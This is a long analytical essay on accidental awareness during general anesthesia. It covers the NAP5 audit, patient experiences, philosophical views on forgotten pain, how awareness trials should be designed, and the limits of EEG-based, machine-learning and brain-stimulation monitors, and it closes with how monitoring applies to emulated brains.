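Every public hospital in the UK and Ireland had a coordinator who passed on each report of awareness first made to the health service between June 2012 and May 2013. The operation could have happened at any time, and one patient had waited 62 years to make a report. A panel that included anesthetists, psychologists and a lay member reviewed the anonymous accounts, first in groups of at least four and then in a larger one. Of 300 reports, the panel judged 141 to be certain, probable or possible awareness during general anesthesia. It classed drug errors separately, such as when someone picks up the wrong syringe and paralyzes a patient who has had no anesthetic.

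A parallel survey estimated that UK hospitals give about 2.8 million general anesthetics a year, which puts the rate at 1 report per 19,600. The rate was much higher when patients were paralyzed with a neuromuscular blocker. The Royal College of Anaesthetists gives 155 cases in about 1.27 million anesthetics with a blocker (1 in 8,200) and 11 in about 1.49 million without one (1 in 135,900). These counts include the drug errors, nearly all of which involved a blocker by definition. Without the 17 cases of paralysis by mistake, the rate with a blocker would still be about 1 in 9,200. Patients given a blocker also tend to have different operations, but that is unlikely to explain most of the remaining fifteenfold difference.

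Six of the 141 patients (4.3 percent) had a depth monitor, always a BIS. Anesthetists used depth monitors in 2.8 percent of all general anesthetics, so about four cases would be expected if the monitors made no difference. The excess could easily be due to chance, and anesthetists also tend to choose the monitor for riskier anesthetics. Among patients who had intravenous anesthesia and a blocker, 2 of the 18 awareness cases (11 percent) had a monitor, compared with 23 percent of all such anesthetics. This suggests a possible benefit, but a result at least that favorable would occur about one time in six if the monitors had no effect.

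One of the six, an elderly man, mentioned nine months after abdominal surgery that he had overheard the surgeons discussing where to make the incision, and he quoted them exactly. His chart showed a BIS in the 40s throughout and an anesthetic gas concentration of 0.9 MAC, so neither kind of alarm would have sounded. He found the experience interesting and was not upset by it.

### What patients describe

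Sandra was 12 when she woke during a routine orthodontic operation. In her account for the audit, she could hear the surgeons chatting but could not move. She had seen films about paralyzed people, so she tried to move each muscle in turn. Eventually she could move one arm, and she punched the surgeon. Afterwards the staff told her she had imagined it, though they went pale when she repeated their conversations. For about fifteen years she had nightmares in which a monster leapt on her and paralyzed her. They stopped when she connected them with the operation.

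*Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* quotes a case report by a physician who woke because her propofol never reached her. Describing the moments before the incision, she wrote, "I realized I had sensation and was going to feel the surgery." She did not know whether she could survive the pain of a whole operation.

About half of the patients in NAP5 described their experience without distress, often as a few sounds or sensations. Of the 141 patients, 42 percent reported being unable to move, 37 percent heard voices or noise, 18 percent felt pain and 11 percent felt unable to breathe. Two patients thought they were already dead. Among those who were distressed, 67 percent were upset mainly by the paralysis and only 11 percent by pain alone.

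Most episodes lasted less than five minutes, and longer ones were not clearly more distressing. Distress seems to have depended more on what the patient believed was happening. One patient felt abdominal pain and could not move, but did not worry much about the paralysis, knowing that "you were supposed to be paralysed during the operation". Another was mistakenly given a blocker before the anesthetic and feared a fatal stroke. The anesthetist said at once, "I know what's happening and I can fix it." The patient had flashbacks for two or three days but little lasting harm.

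Pandit and Cook therefore recommend that anesthetists who suspect awareness immediately speak to the patient and give more anesthetic. They think reassurance probably helps more than trying to erase the memory with drugs afterwards.

### Lasting harm

The panel judged that 41 percent of the patients had moderate or severe longer-term harm, such as nightmares, flashbacks or a fear of future surgery that affected daily life. Harm was closely associated with distress during the operation:

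| | Moderate or severe harm | Little or no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed at the time | 55 | 15 |
| Not distressed | 2 | 66 |

The odds ratio is (55 ÷ 15) ÷ (2 ÷ 66), or 121. This probably overstates the link between distress and harm, because the panel usually rated both from the same secondhand account, and a patient who has had years of nightmares may remember the operation as worse than it was. But patients who reported within days may have developed symptoms after the panel rated them.

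Psychological trauma without paralysis is evidently rare, but it does happen. The audit describes four patients who had not received a blocker, and the panel rated their harm as none, low, moderate and severe, one in each category. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, says that trauma occurred only in patients who had received a blocker, which the audit's data do not quite support.

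Estimates of how many aware patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder range from 0 to 70 percent, largely because the studies are small and recruit patients in different ways. The WFSA's figure of 43 percent may come from a study that Pandit and Cook describe, in which 15 of 35 aware patients passed a screening threshold for symptoms. Only five of the 35 (14 percent) had the full set of symptoms needed for a diagnosis, which is close to a pooled estimate of about 15 percent. About 16 percent of comparable patients who had not been aware also had symptoms, since surgery can be traumatic even without awareness. *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* reports that symptoms begin 7 to 243 days after surgery and typically last four to six years.

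### Why interviews find so many more cases

Structured interviews find awareness in about 1 patient in 600, so NAP5's rate of about 1 in 20,000 implies that only one aware patient in 30 or 40 tells the hospital without being asked.

The panel's strictness explains little of the gap. Even if all 471 initial requests to file a report had been for true cases, the rate would have been only about 1 in 6,000. Most of the missing patients must have said nothing to staff, or told someone who did not pass it on.

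Pandit and Cook suggest that patients may not report awareness because the experience was too trivial to mention or too traumatic to talk about. There is some evidence for each reason. One patient in another study reported awareness when interviewed but considered it so trivial that he did not want to discuss it further. In the NAP5 audit, some patients had avoided medical care for decades, and one had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Nobody knows which reason is more common, so we can't tell whether the audit found most of the serious cases or missed many of the worst.

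Memories can take time to surface. Of 18 cases of awareness in one study, interviewers found 6 in the recovery area, 7 more within three days and 5 more within two weeks. Pandit and Cook suggest that the memory of waking up normally after surgery may mask the earlier memory until the newer one fades. They also describe a woman who, during her cesarean section, forgot she was having one and thought someone was raping her. Her memory of this returned gradually over several months.

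Repeated questioning might help a patient retrieve a real memory, but it might also create a false one. Pandit and Cook found no earlier critique of the standard interview. A few false positives might explain some of a thirtyfold gap, but they would not explain all of it.

Neither method can find an experience that left no memory. In the 2017 hand-squeeze study, 4.6 percent of patients responded to a command after intubation. If the same share of the 1.27 million UK patients who receive a blocker each year would respond, that is roughly 58,500 people. Interviews would find about 2,100 cases, at a rate of 1 in 600 patients, and the audit found 155. The 58,500 figure is the least certain, because not all of these patients have a breathing tube and the study's hospitals may not be typical of Britain.

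### Forgetting without losing consciousness

A person can understand a sentence and act on it without forming a lasting memory of it. Understanding requires holding the words in mind for a few seconds, but to remember them an hour later, the brain must stabilize the memory over the following minutes, a process called consolidation. Low doses of most hypnotics disrupt consolidation, as do benzodiazepines such as midazolam, which is why doctors use them for procedures in which the patient stays responsive.

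The response and memory curves from the 1997 volunteer study suggest that at a BIS of 75, about 80 percent of sedated volunteers would still respond to a voice but only about 19 percent would later remember the test word or picture. Roughly 6 in 10 would therefore respond and then forget. A single word or picture is easier to forget than an incision, so the share who would forget surgery could be smaller.

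The hand-squeeze studies show that surgical patients can also respond and then forget. Pandit and Cook report that in most episodes of wakefulness in Russell's 1993 study of midazolam and alfentanil, the women did not sweat or shed tears, and their pulse and blood pressure did not rise. Without the hand test, an anesthesiologist would have had no sign, during surgery or afterward, that they had been awake.

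However, some patients still remember after receiving midazolam, which was used in 16 percent of the NAP5 cases. It was used in only 2.3 percent of general anesthetics in the activity survey, but this difference doesn't show that midazolam causes awareness. The survey may have undercounted it, and anesthetists may choose it for frail patients who cannot tolerate much hypnotic.

Patients with no conscious memory may also retain something. Psychologists played words such as "tractor" to anesthetized patients and later asked them for the first word they thought of beginning with "tra-". The patients were more likely than usual to answer "tractor", even when their BIS had stayed below 60 and they did not remember hearing the word. This is implicit memory, which affects behavior without any feeling of remembering. It does not prove that the patients were conscious, since a brain might process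 a word unconsciously. Whether implicit memories of surgery cause harm is unknown, but a classification that NAP5 used has a category for patients who develop nightmares or post-traumatic stress after being awake, without recalling why.

### Dennett's amnestic

Philosophers have long wondered whether anesthesia prevents pain or only the memory of it. *Inverse p-zombies*, an essay on consciousness and anesthesia, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that some people think it possible that a patient feels everything and "simply forgets it completely".

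Dennett (1978) turned this possibility into a thought experiment in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*. He wanted to know what it would take to write a program that feels pain, which requires some account of what pain is. He imagined giving a surgical patient curare, which paralyzes, and an "amnestic", which leaves experience intact during the operation but erases the memory afterwards. In Rapaport's (2011) summary, the patient feels the pain, cannot show it and does not remember it.

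Afterwards, nobody could tell that the combination was not a normal anesthetic, because the surgeon saw a still body and the patient sincerely says she felt nothing. If a hospital secretly switched to the combination, its awareness rate as measured by interviews would be zero.

Dennett also reports that a prominent anesthesiologist told him that when staff suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, a drug that impairs memory, to get themselves "off the hook". It didn't always work, which is unsurprising because such drugs are much better at preventing new memories than at erasing existing ones.

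The thought experiment shows that a patient's later report cannot settle whether she was in pain. Dennett argued that our ordinary beliefs about pain conflict, not that there must be a hidden fact about her pain that only she could have known. We think people cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain, and that pain is by its nature awful, yet some patients on morphine say they still have the pain but no longer mind it. He concluded that no theory could satisfy all of these beliefs, and therefore that no programmer could build a computer that satisfied them.

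In his essay on dreams in *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett proposes that to experience something is to record it, however briefly and whether or not the person can recall it later. Something that leaves no trace, even for a moment, was plausibly never experienced. He offers this as a useful revision of our concepts rather than a discovered truth.

By Dennett's standard, a patient may have experienced surgery that she later forgets. If she hears "squeeze twice if you are in pain" and squeezes twice, she has kept the instruction in mind long enough to act on it. By that standard she has recorded it, even if the record is gone a minute later.

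### When is the pain bad?

The simplest view is that pain is bad for a person while she feels it, and that forgetting it later cannot change what happened. In an editorial, the ethicist Julian Savulescu retells a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* that supports this view. You need an excruciating operation for which no anesthetic exists, and afterwards the doctors will give you a drug that erases the memory. You wake up in the hospital, and the staff cannot tell whether you had the operation yesterday or are still due to have it.

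Almost everyone would hope that the operation was yesterday. If pain were bad only because of the memories it leaves, you would have no reason to dread an operation still to come, since you would forget that one too. Your relief that the operation is over doesn't show that past, forgotten pain does not matter. People are also relieved when pain they remember well is over, so the relief reflects a preference for having pain behind us and has little to do with forgetting.

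A more serious objection is that memory adds to suffering while it is happening. Much of what is terrible about a long operation without anesthesia is knowing that it has already gone on for ten minutes and will continue. A patient who forgets each moment as it passes could feel pain but not that mounting dread. This is a good reason to think some forgotten pain is less bad than it would be for a fully alert person, but not to dismiss it, because most people would not ignore the pain of an infant who has little sense of time. Brief episodes also caused severe distress in NAP5, so dread can develop quickly.

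Those who think the harm lies mainly in the aftermath can point to how long it lasts. Five minutes of awareness may be followed by five years of flashbacks, avoidance of doctors and disturbed sleep. A patient who remembers nothing and has no symptoms goes home to the same life she would have had if she had been unconscious. Medicine also seems to accept forgotten discomfort already, since patients sedated for minor procedures often respond and later forget. Pandit and Cook suggest that the wakefulness found by the hand test may be much like this sedation.

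The comparison with sedation is weaker than it looks, because sedated patients usually know beforehand that they may be partly awake, and they can groan or pull away, which prompts staff to help. Paralyzed patients who were promised unconsciousness have had no such warning and can't move or make a sound to get help.

The aftermath view also has unacceptable consequences if it is a complete account of why suffering is bad. The blog Conscious Entities (2013) recalls an argument attributed to military interrogators, that torturing prisoners is acceptable if the plan is to kill them anyway, because they won't remember it. A defender of the view could say that torture is wrong for other reasons, such as violating the prisoner's rights. But then the prisoner's agony would be no part of why torture is wrong, which is hard to believe.

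The view also has an internal problem. Flashbacks and nightmares are bad largely because of how they feel while they are happening, even if the person has forgotten them by the next day. If distress caused by a memory of surgery counts, it is hard to see why distress during the surgery should not.

So forgotten suffering counts, and any suffering afterward adds to the harm. It is harder to say how much weight each deserves, especially when preventing a few minutes of awareness in a frail patient risks dangerously low blood pressure. Patients appear to want protection from both. According to Inside Story's review of Kate Cole-Adams's book on anesthesia, people accept a gap in consciousness to avoid suffering at the time and to keep it out of their memory.

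### What a trial should count

The two views can favor different treatments. Imagine a trial with three groups of 1,000 patients, all with one hand free of the paralyzing drug:

| Treatment | Responded to command | Signaled pain | Remembered it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Usual dose plus an amnesic | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Higher dose of hypnotic | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The amnesic is the best option if only the aftermath matters, but if pain matters when it is felt, the amnesic has achieved almost nothing and the higher dose has spared 20 people. The large BIS trials counted only the outcome in the last column, so they could not have distinguished a drug that prevents consciousness from one that prevents memory.

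About half of the patients in NAP5 who had recall were not distressed, so recall is not an ideal outcome even for someone who cares only about the aftermath. A trial focused on the aftermath should count patients who remember being awake and develop lasting symptoms, with follow-up of at least eight months because symptoms can start late. Counting symptoms in all patients would not work because awareness is too rare. If it affects 1 patient in 1,000 and raises the rate of symptoms from 16 to 43 percent, it raises the rate across the whole trial by less than 0.03 percentage points. To find out whether forgotten awareness also causes symptoms, investigators could follow patients who responded to commands but remember nothing and compare them with similar patients who did not respond.

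If pain is bad when felt, even if it is later forgotten, the trial's main outcome should be patients' responses during surgery. These should include signals of distress as well as pain, because paralysis upset NAP5's patients more often than pain did. Staff would have to give more anesthetic as soon as anyone responded, so the trial could count episodes but not measure how long they would otherwise have lasted. Patients with a free hand can signal for help, which probably makes waking less frightening than it is under complete paralysis.

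A trial that counted responses could also be much smaller. It would need about 1,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 4.6 to 2.3 percent, compared with 47,000 to detect a halving of recall from 1 in 1,000. Investigators could interview the same patients afterwards and report responses and recall separately, so that a drug that only erased the memory would not appear to have prevented the suffering.

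## Other brain measures: raw EEG, learned models and brain stimulation

A replacement for the BIS should detect when a person is awake even if her muscles are paralyzed. Most of the EEG measures that Halder and colleagues tried on awake, paralyzed volunteers failed to do this. Researchers have also proposed having clinicians read the EEG themselves, training computer models on it, stimulating the brain and recording its response, and looking for signs that the patient is trying to move. To judge each method, we need to know what it responds to, how its developers knew who was conscious, and whether anyone has tried it on people who were awake and paralyzed.

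### Reading the waves instead of the number

An anesthesiologist can read the EEG directly as a raw trace or as a spectrogram, which many monitors call a density spectral array. Romagnoli and colleagues describe the spectrogram as a chart with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and power shown in color. Red and orange mean strong activity, and blue means weak.

Under propofol or a common anesthetic gas, the chart usually shows a bright band below 4 Hz (delta) and another around 10 Hz (alpha). Berger-Estilita and colleagues list this frontal alpha–delta pattern as one of the general signs that an anesthetic has caused loss of consciousness.

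The frontal alpha band differs from the alpha rhythm of a relaxed, awake person, which is strongest at the back of the head. *Lack of Responsiveness during the Onset and Offset of Sevoflurane Anesthesia* used 128 electrodes to track the change from one to the other in volunteers, who were prompted to respond every five seconds. The volunteers were unresponsive when the waking rhythm was gone, but the shift to the front was gradual. A forehead sensor records little from the back of the head, so a clinician has to rely mainly on the frontal pattern.

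Reading the EEG directly still has advantages. Berger-Estilita and colleagues warn that processed monitors may miss burst suppression, particularly in older adults, but a trained reader could see it in the trace. An index may also misrepresent the brain's response to pain. In a lightly anesthetized patient, a painful stimulus often increases activity between 12 and 25 Hz. At higher doses of anesthetic, it can strengthen the slow waves instead, which may lower the index even as surgery disturbs the brain more.

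The evidence from awake paralysis is encouraging but incomplete. The raw EEG of Schuller's volunteers still looked like that of an awake person, but his team already knew the volunteers were awake. A fairer test would mix those recordings with others from anesthetized patients and ask clinicians to sort them without being told which were which. Halder and colleagues suggest that alpha power may become important if anesthesiologists start reading spectrograms, but they tested only a computer classifier, not human readers.

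How well clinicians would do also depends on their training, which Berger-Estilita and colleagues say varies widely. For their 2026 consensus, 33 experts considered 191 possible learning outcomes over four rounds. In the first three rounds, an outcome was accepted if at least 80 percent of the panel scored it 9 or 10 out of 10. The last round was a yes-or-no vote with the same 80 percent threshold. The panel accepted only 58 outcomes and agreed more about the fundamentals than about advanced topics. Nobody has yet shown that anesthesiologists who achieve these outcomes are better at recognizing a conscious patient.

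### Patients who respond while showing the pattern

Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, used the isolated forearm technique to test whether patients showing this EEG pattern could still respond. They recorded the frontal EEG of 90 patients at three hospitals and decided in advance that one patient responding while showing the pattern would refute the idea that it guarantees unconsciousness.

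Six patients squeezed on command. Three did so immediately after intubation, while their EEG showed strong delta and alpha activity. The other three, all at the third hospital, responded later and did not show this pattern. They had received ketamine and less anesthetic gas than patients at the other two hospitals. None of the depth indices that Gaskell and colleagues calculated reliably separated the responders from the other patients.

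Brown, Purdon and colleagues (2018), in *Using EEG markers to make inferences about anaesthetic-induced altered states of arousal*, objected that the data came from a mixed group of patients at several hospitals. They also said the data contradicted the conclusion that no EEG measure reliably tracked the responses.

Their objection is strongest against that broad conclusion. The first two hospitals had only three responders, so the study could have detected only a very large difference between the EEGs of responders and nonresponders, and ketamine complicates the comparison at the third. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a patient can respond while the pattern is present, and Gaskell's team found three. We can't estimate from these cases how common this is, because three out of six is compatible with anything from 12 to 88 percent of responders showing the pattern.

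*The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia*, a German review, offers an explanation. Anesthesiologists put the electrodes on the forehead because it is hairless and easy to reach, but other parts of the brain may still be active enough for a patient to follow a command. The review also suggests that anesthetic gases may cause a dissociated state more often than people had assumed, changing what patients experience instead of ending it. This is close to Pandit's idea of dysanaesthesia.

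### A model trained to reproduce the BIS

A machine-learning model learns from examples that each pair a stretch of EEG with a label, the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. What the model learns to measure therefore depends on where the labels came from.

In *Predicting depth of anaesthesia from single-channel EEG using a deep TCN-BiLSTM-attention model*, Kriplani, Kumar and Singh (2026) trained a neural network to predict BIS values from a single channel of forehead EEG. The data came from 24 surgical patients, whose BIS monitors recorded a value every five seconds. The researchers cut the EEG into 33,435 five-second pieces and labelled each with its BIS value.

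The predictions were off by 4.5 points on average when the researchers picked the test pieces at random. This error is misleadingly low because they had trained the model on other pieces from the same patients, some recorded only seconds earlier. For patients left out of the training data, the average error was 6.0 points.

Both figures measure agreement with the BIS, which is different from agreement with the patient's state. The model's total error has two parts:

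model − true value = (model − BIS) + (BIS − true value)

Suppose an awake, paralyzed patient has a BIS of 49, when a correct reading would be 95. A model that copies the BIS perfectly also gives 49. Its measured error is zero because it is scored against the BIS, but its reading is 46 points too low. Training can't correct this, because it only reduces the difference between the model's reading and the BIS.

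A model trained to predict the BIS from the EEG can be slightly better than the BIS itself if some of the BIS's errors are random, because the model can't predict those errors and will tend to average them out. But the fall in the BIS during paralysis follows from the recorded signal in a regular way, so a good model will reproduce it.

Recording in this dataset began five minutes before the anesthetic, when the patients' muscles still worked, and all the patients received a neuromuscular blocker as they were being anesthetized. The model was therefore trained mostly on examples of wakefulness with muscle activity and anesthesia with paralysis. Its input included frequencies up to 50 Hz, where the EMG overlaps the EEG, so it could have learned to use muscle activity as a sign of being awake. Some patients may also have received ketamine, which can make the BIS label too high.

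The model may respond late, too. To steady its output, Kriplani and colleagues blended each new estimate with the previous output:

new output = α × new estimate + (1 − α) × previous output

For unseen patients, the best value of α was usually 0.05 or 0.10. If a patient woke and the model's raw estimates jumped from 45 to 90, the output would take about 20 seconds to pass 60 with an α of 0.10, and about 40 seconds with 0.05. Any delay in the BIS labels would add to that. Smoothing reduced the average error from 7.1 to 6.0 points because most of the recordings came from steady anesthesia, where a slow response matters much less than it does when a patient is waking up.

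Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the BIS alone is a limitation, and propose comparing the model with other depth measures and with clinicians' judgments. These comparisons would help with some errors, such as those caused by ketamine. But other EEG indices also fall during awake paralysis, and a clinician may not realize that a motionless patient is awake.

### Models trained on responses and reports

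Other researchers have used labels that come from the person instead of another monitor. *White-Box Algorithms Could Invite More EEG-Based Monitoring In The OR* (Borfitz, 2021) describes models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital. The team used recordings of ten volunteers who were given rising doses of propofol and tried to respond to a simple request until they no longer could. They trained the models on seven volunteers and tested them on the other three, then on 27 surgical patients under propofol and 17 under sevoflurane. Accuracy was high with propofol and slightly lower with sevoflurane.

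These models still rely on the assumption that an unresponsive person is unconscious, although they do not inherit the errors of the BIS. The volunteers also had to be able to move to respond, so the training data included no examples of someone awake and fully paralyzed.

Emery Brown, one of the developers, told Borfitz that waking during surgery would be "virtually impossible" if anesthesiologists used the EEG. Gaskell's three responders are evidence against a claim that strong, though Brown disputes the interpretation of that study's data. He and Patrick Purdon, his co-author on the letter, have a commercial interest because they founded a company that is developing EEG technology for anesthesia. The company's long-term goal is a system that adjusts the drugs automatically. If such a system mistook an awake, paralyzed patient for a deeply anesthetized one, it could reduce her dose before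 anyone looked at the trace.

The labels in *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness* account for paralysis more directly. Investigators asked 40 surgical patients every 30 seconds to squeeze a hand. When they gave the blocker succinylcholine, they used the isolated forearm technique so that a patient could still answer while her facial muscles were paralyzed. A model needs examples like these to learn the difference between being awake and having muscle tone.

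Reports after waking can distinguish dreaming from awareness of the room, which a hand squeeze cannot do. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a scoping review, describes a study in which Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke volunteers and analyzed the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. They looked for markers in people sedated with dexmedetomidine, then tested those markers under propofol and in natural sleep. Volunteers who had been dreaming, cut off from their surroundings, had stronger slow waves than those who had been aware of the room. But none of the sedated volunteers were surgical patients, and the review found only seven studies that used brain recordings to examine dreaming under anesthesia.

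A single scale from 0 to 100 is poorly suited to describing dreaming. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*, which uses deep learning to measure arousal and awareness separately, points out that a person in REM sleep can have low arousal but vivid experiences. One number would have to place the dreamer, who is neither awake nor unconscious, somewhere between the two.

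*Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia* describes an experiment that shows how researchers could get better labels. The investigators gave 25 volunteers propofol and an opioid, paralyzed them except for one forearm, and then lowered the propofol. They based each volunteer's dose on the previous volunteer's response, which kept the group close to the level at which about half would answer. After a painful stimulus, 10 volunteers answered questions with the free hand and 15 did not. The investigators used functional MRI, which is impractical during surgery, but the same design would work with an EEG. Because both groups were paralyzed, a measure could not separate them by detecting muscle tone in the face.

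### Stimulating the brain and measuring the echo

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how the cortex responds to a deliberate disturbance. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse that makes the cortex beneath it fire, and an EEG with many electrodes records the response. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* used 62 channels and analyzed the 300 milliseconds after each pulse.

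Software estimates where in the cortex the activity came from and builds a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment. A cell gets a 1 if the pulse caused a statistically significant response there and a 0 otherwise. The software then compresses the table with the Lempel–Ziv method, which Halder and colleagues also applied to ordinary EEG, and adjusts the result so that recordings can be compared.

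A response that stays in one place produces a table of mostly zeros, which compresses well. A response that spreads everywhere in the same form also compresses well, because the table's rows repeat. The index is high only when many areas respond in different ways. It is based on the theory that a conscious brain is both connected and varied.

The best evidence comes from people who could report their experiences afterward. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* reanalyzed recordings of 15 healthy volunteers, awake and under xenon, propofol or ketamine. On waking, those given xenon or propofol reported no experiences, while all those given ketamine reported dreams. PCI values were above the threshold of 0.31 during wakefulness and ketamine, and below it during xenon and propofol. The PCI did much better here than the BIS does with ketamine,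 because it matched the volunteers' later reports even though they had been unresponsive.

Perfect separation in 15 anesthetized people is still compatible with a true error rate as high as 18 percent. The volunteers' state is also uncertain, because some of those under propofol may have had experiences and forgotten them.

The index also separates groups of brain-injured patients. The brain-stimulation study cites earlier ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness. But doctors made those diagnoses from behavior. A high value in an apparently vegetative patient might reflect hidden consciousness or an error in the index, and her behavior could not settle which. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) used the cautious title *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive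 Patients* for their work with the index.

During surgery, a high PCI would be ambiguous in another way, because a patient dreaming about a beach and a patient who felt the incision could both score above the threshold. An anesthesiologist needs to tell them apart. Another measure might help, since Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018) found that *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*.

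Halder and colleagues expect muscle to affect the PCI less than it affects ordinary EEG measures. This is plausible because averaging many responses should mostly cancel out muscle activity unrelated to the magnetic pulse. But the pulse can make the scalp muscles twitch, always at the same delay, and averaging would preserve that signal. A neuromuscular blocker would remove the twitch. Someone should therefore measure the PCI in awake volunteers before and after paralysis, as Schuller did with the BIS.

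### Why these tests are slow

The brain's response to one pulse is small compared with its ongoing activity. Averaging helps because the response is similar each time and the background is not. With N repetitions, the background shrinks by a factor of √N:

remaining background = background ÷ √N

If the response is 5 microvolts and the background is 20, the background hides the response in a single recording. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces the background to 2 microvolts, so the response becomes visible.

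The PCI needs about 100 pulses, according to Halder and colleagues. At one pulse every two seconds, that takes more than three minutes. If a patient woke halfway through, the average would mix her responses from before and after waking, and the PCI might not cross the threshold until the next round. Most of the awareness episodes in the NAP5 audit lasted less than five minutes. The coil and the large electrode cap would also be awkward to use around a surgical team.

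Evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to sensory stimuli such as a sound or a touch, have the same problem. They need no magnetic coil, but each response is small, so investigators still have to repeat the stimulus and average the responses.

Estimating complexity from ordinary EEG, without any pulses, would save time. The 2025 reanalysis of the 15 volunteers explored this, drawing on models in which the brain's response to a pulse and its spontaneous activity depend on the same dynamics. But this would bring back the muscle problem that made ordinary Lempel–Ziv complexity fail in awake paralysis.

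### Looking for an attempt to move

A paralyzed patient can still try to move, and the attempt changes the EEG over the part of the cortex that controls movement. A brain–computer interface, software that turns brain activity into a signal, could in principle detect the attempt without any muscle activity.

Doctors have used a similar approach after brain injury. Columbia University's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* describes a study in which researchers told 104 unresponsive intensive care patients to move their hands and used machine learning to look for a response in the EEG. Nearly 1 in 7 showed a response, and they were more likely to recover. The others may have been unconscious, but some may have been asleep, unable to understand the instruction or too confused to follow it.

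Blokland, Farquhar and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Novel Monitor of Intraoperative Awareness*, proposed monitoring surgical patients for attempted movement. They trained a classifier on ten healthy, awake volunteers who made three-second movements. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, then paralyzed one forearm in each of four volunteers by injecting rocuronium below a cuff. The cuff kept the drug in the arm, the reverse of the isolated forearm technique. The researchers detected the volunteers' attempts to move the paralyzed hand.

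Of the methods described here, this one has come closest to a direct test in awake paralysis, but the volunteers' faces and scalps were not paralyzed. People who try hard to move a hand may also clench their jaw or frown, and the classifier could have picked up some of that muscle activity. The volunteers were also fully alert and knew when to try.

A patient who wakes during surgery gets no such cue. Rimbert, Riff and colleagues (2019) explain in *Median Nerve Stimulation Based BCI* that the software has no trigger to mark when an attempt might occur, so it must search the whole recording. Checking every five seconds during a two-hour operation would mean 1,440 checks, so even a 1 percent error rate would produce about 14 false alarms per patient.

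Rimbert's team proposed stimulating the median nerve at the wrist as a regular trigger, so that the software could look for signs of attempted movement at known moments. Rimbert, Lelarge and colleagues published a plan to test this in anesthetized patients in *Detection of Motor Cerebral Activity After Median Nerve Stimulation During General Anesthesia* (2023).

The method assumes that patients who wake will try to move, as Sandra did in the NAP5 audit. But Pandit points out that patients rarely use a free hand unprompted, which suggests that some will not. Detecting attempted movement would miss these patients, so the anesthesiologist would still need to ask patients to try to move.

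## How reading an emulated brain resembles monitoring an anesthetized one

Every method of monitoring a surgical patient's brain works from outside, and most record through skin, bone and muscle. If a brain ran as software, its developers could read its activity directly from the computer's memory. A welfare readout for an emulated brain would therefore avoid some of the depth monitors' errors, but its designers would still have to decide which patterns of activity indicate suffering.

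### What an emulation would be

To emulate a brain, scientists would scan it in detail and build a software model of its physiology. Sandberg (2014) writes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that the model's parts should affect one another in essentially the same way as the parts of the original. Nobody yet knows how much detail the model would need, though it would not have to copy every molecule.

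Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of her brain would either recall the event or report that it could not.

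The distinction between a simulation and an emulation matters for welfare because a simulation might complain of pain only because people complain in the text it learned from. An emulation's complaint would have the same kind of internal cause as the original person's, though that does not prove the emulation feels anything.

### What exists in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. When they wrote, nobody had recorded that share of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish. Complete wiring diagrams existed for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In humans, the largest piece mapped in comparable detail was a cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked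 only 104 of its neurons.

Much larger simulations exist, but they do not copy any particular brain. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times slower than the activity it modeled.

The most advanced claims of brain emulation concern flies. In March 2026, Eon Systems said it had connected a virtual body to a model of a fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the virtual fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Without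 that link, outsiders cannot check how much of the behavior comes from the simulated neurons.

Later in 2026, scientists released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Programmers soon had virtual flies playing video games, and some onlookers worried that people were torturing them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He found that most demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, made little use of what it saw and could not cope with a new track.

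Mineault's findings about the code are more certain than his flat denial of consciousness, which nobody can test directly. The findings also show that lifelike behavior can be a poor guide to what a brain model is doing.

### Sandberg's case for caution

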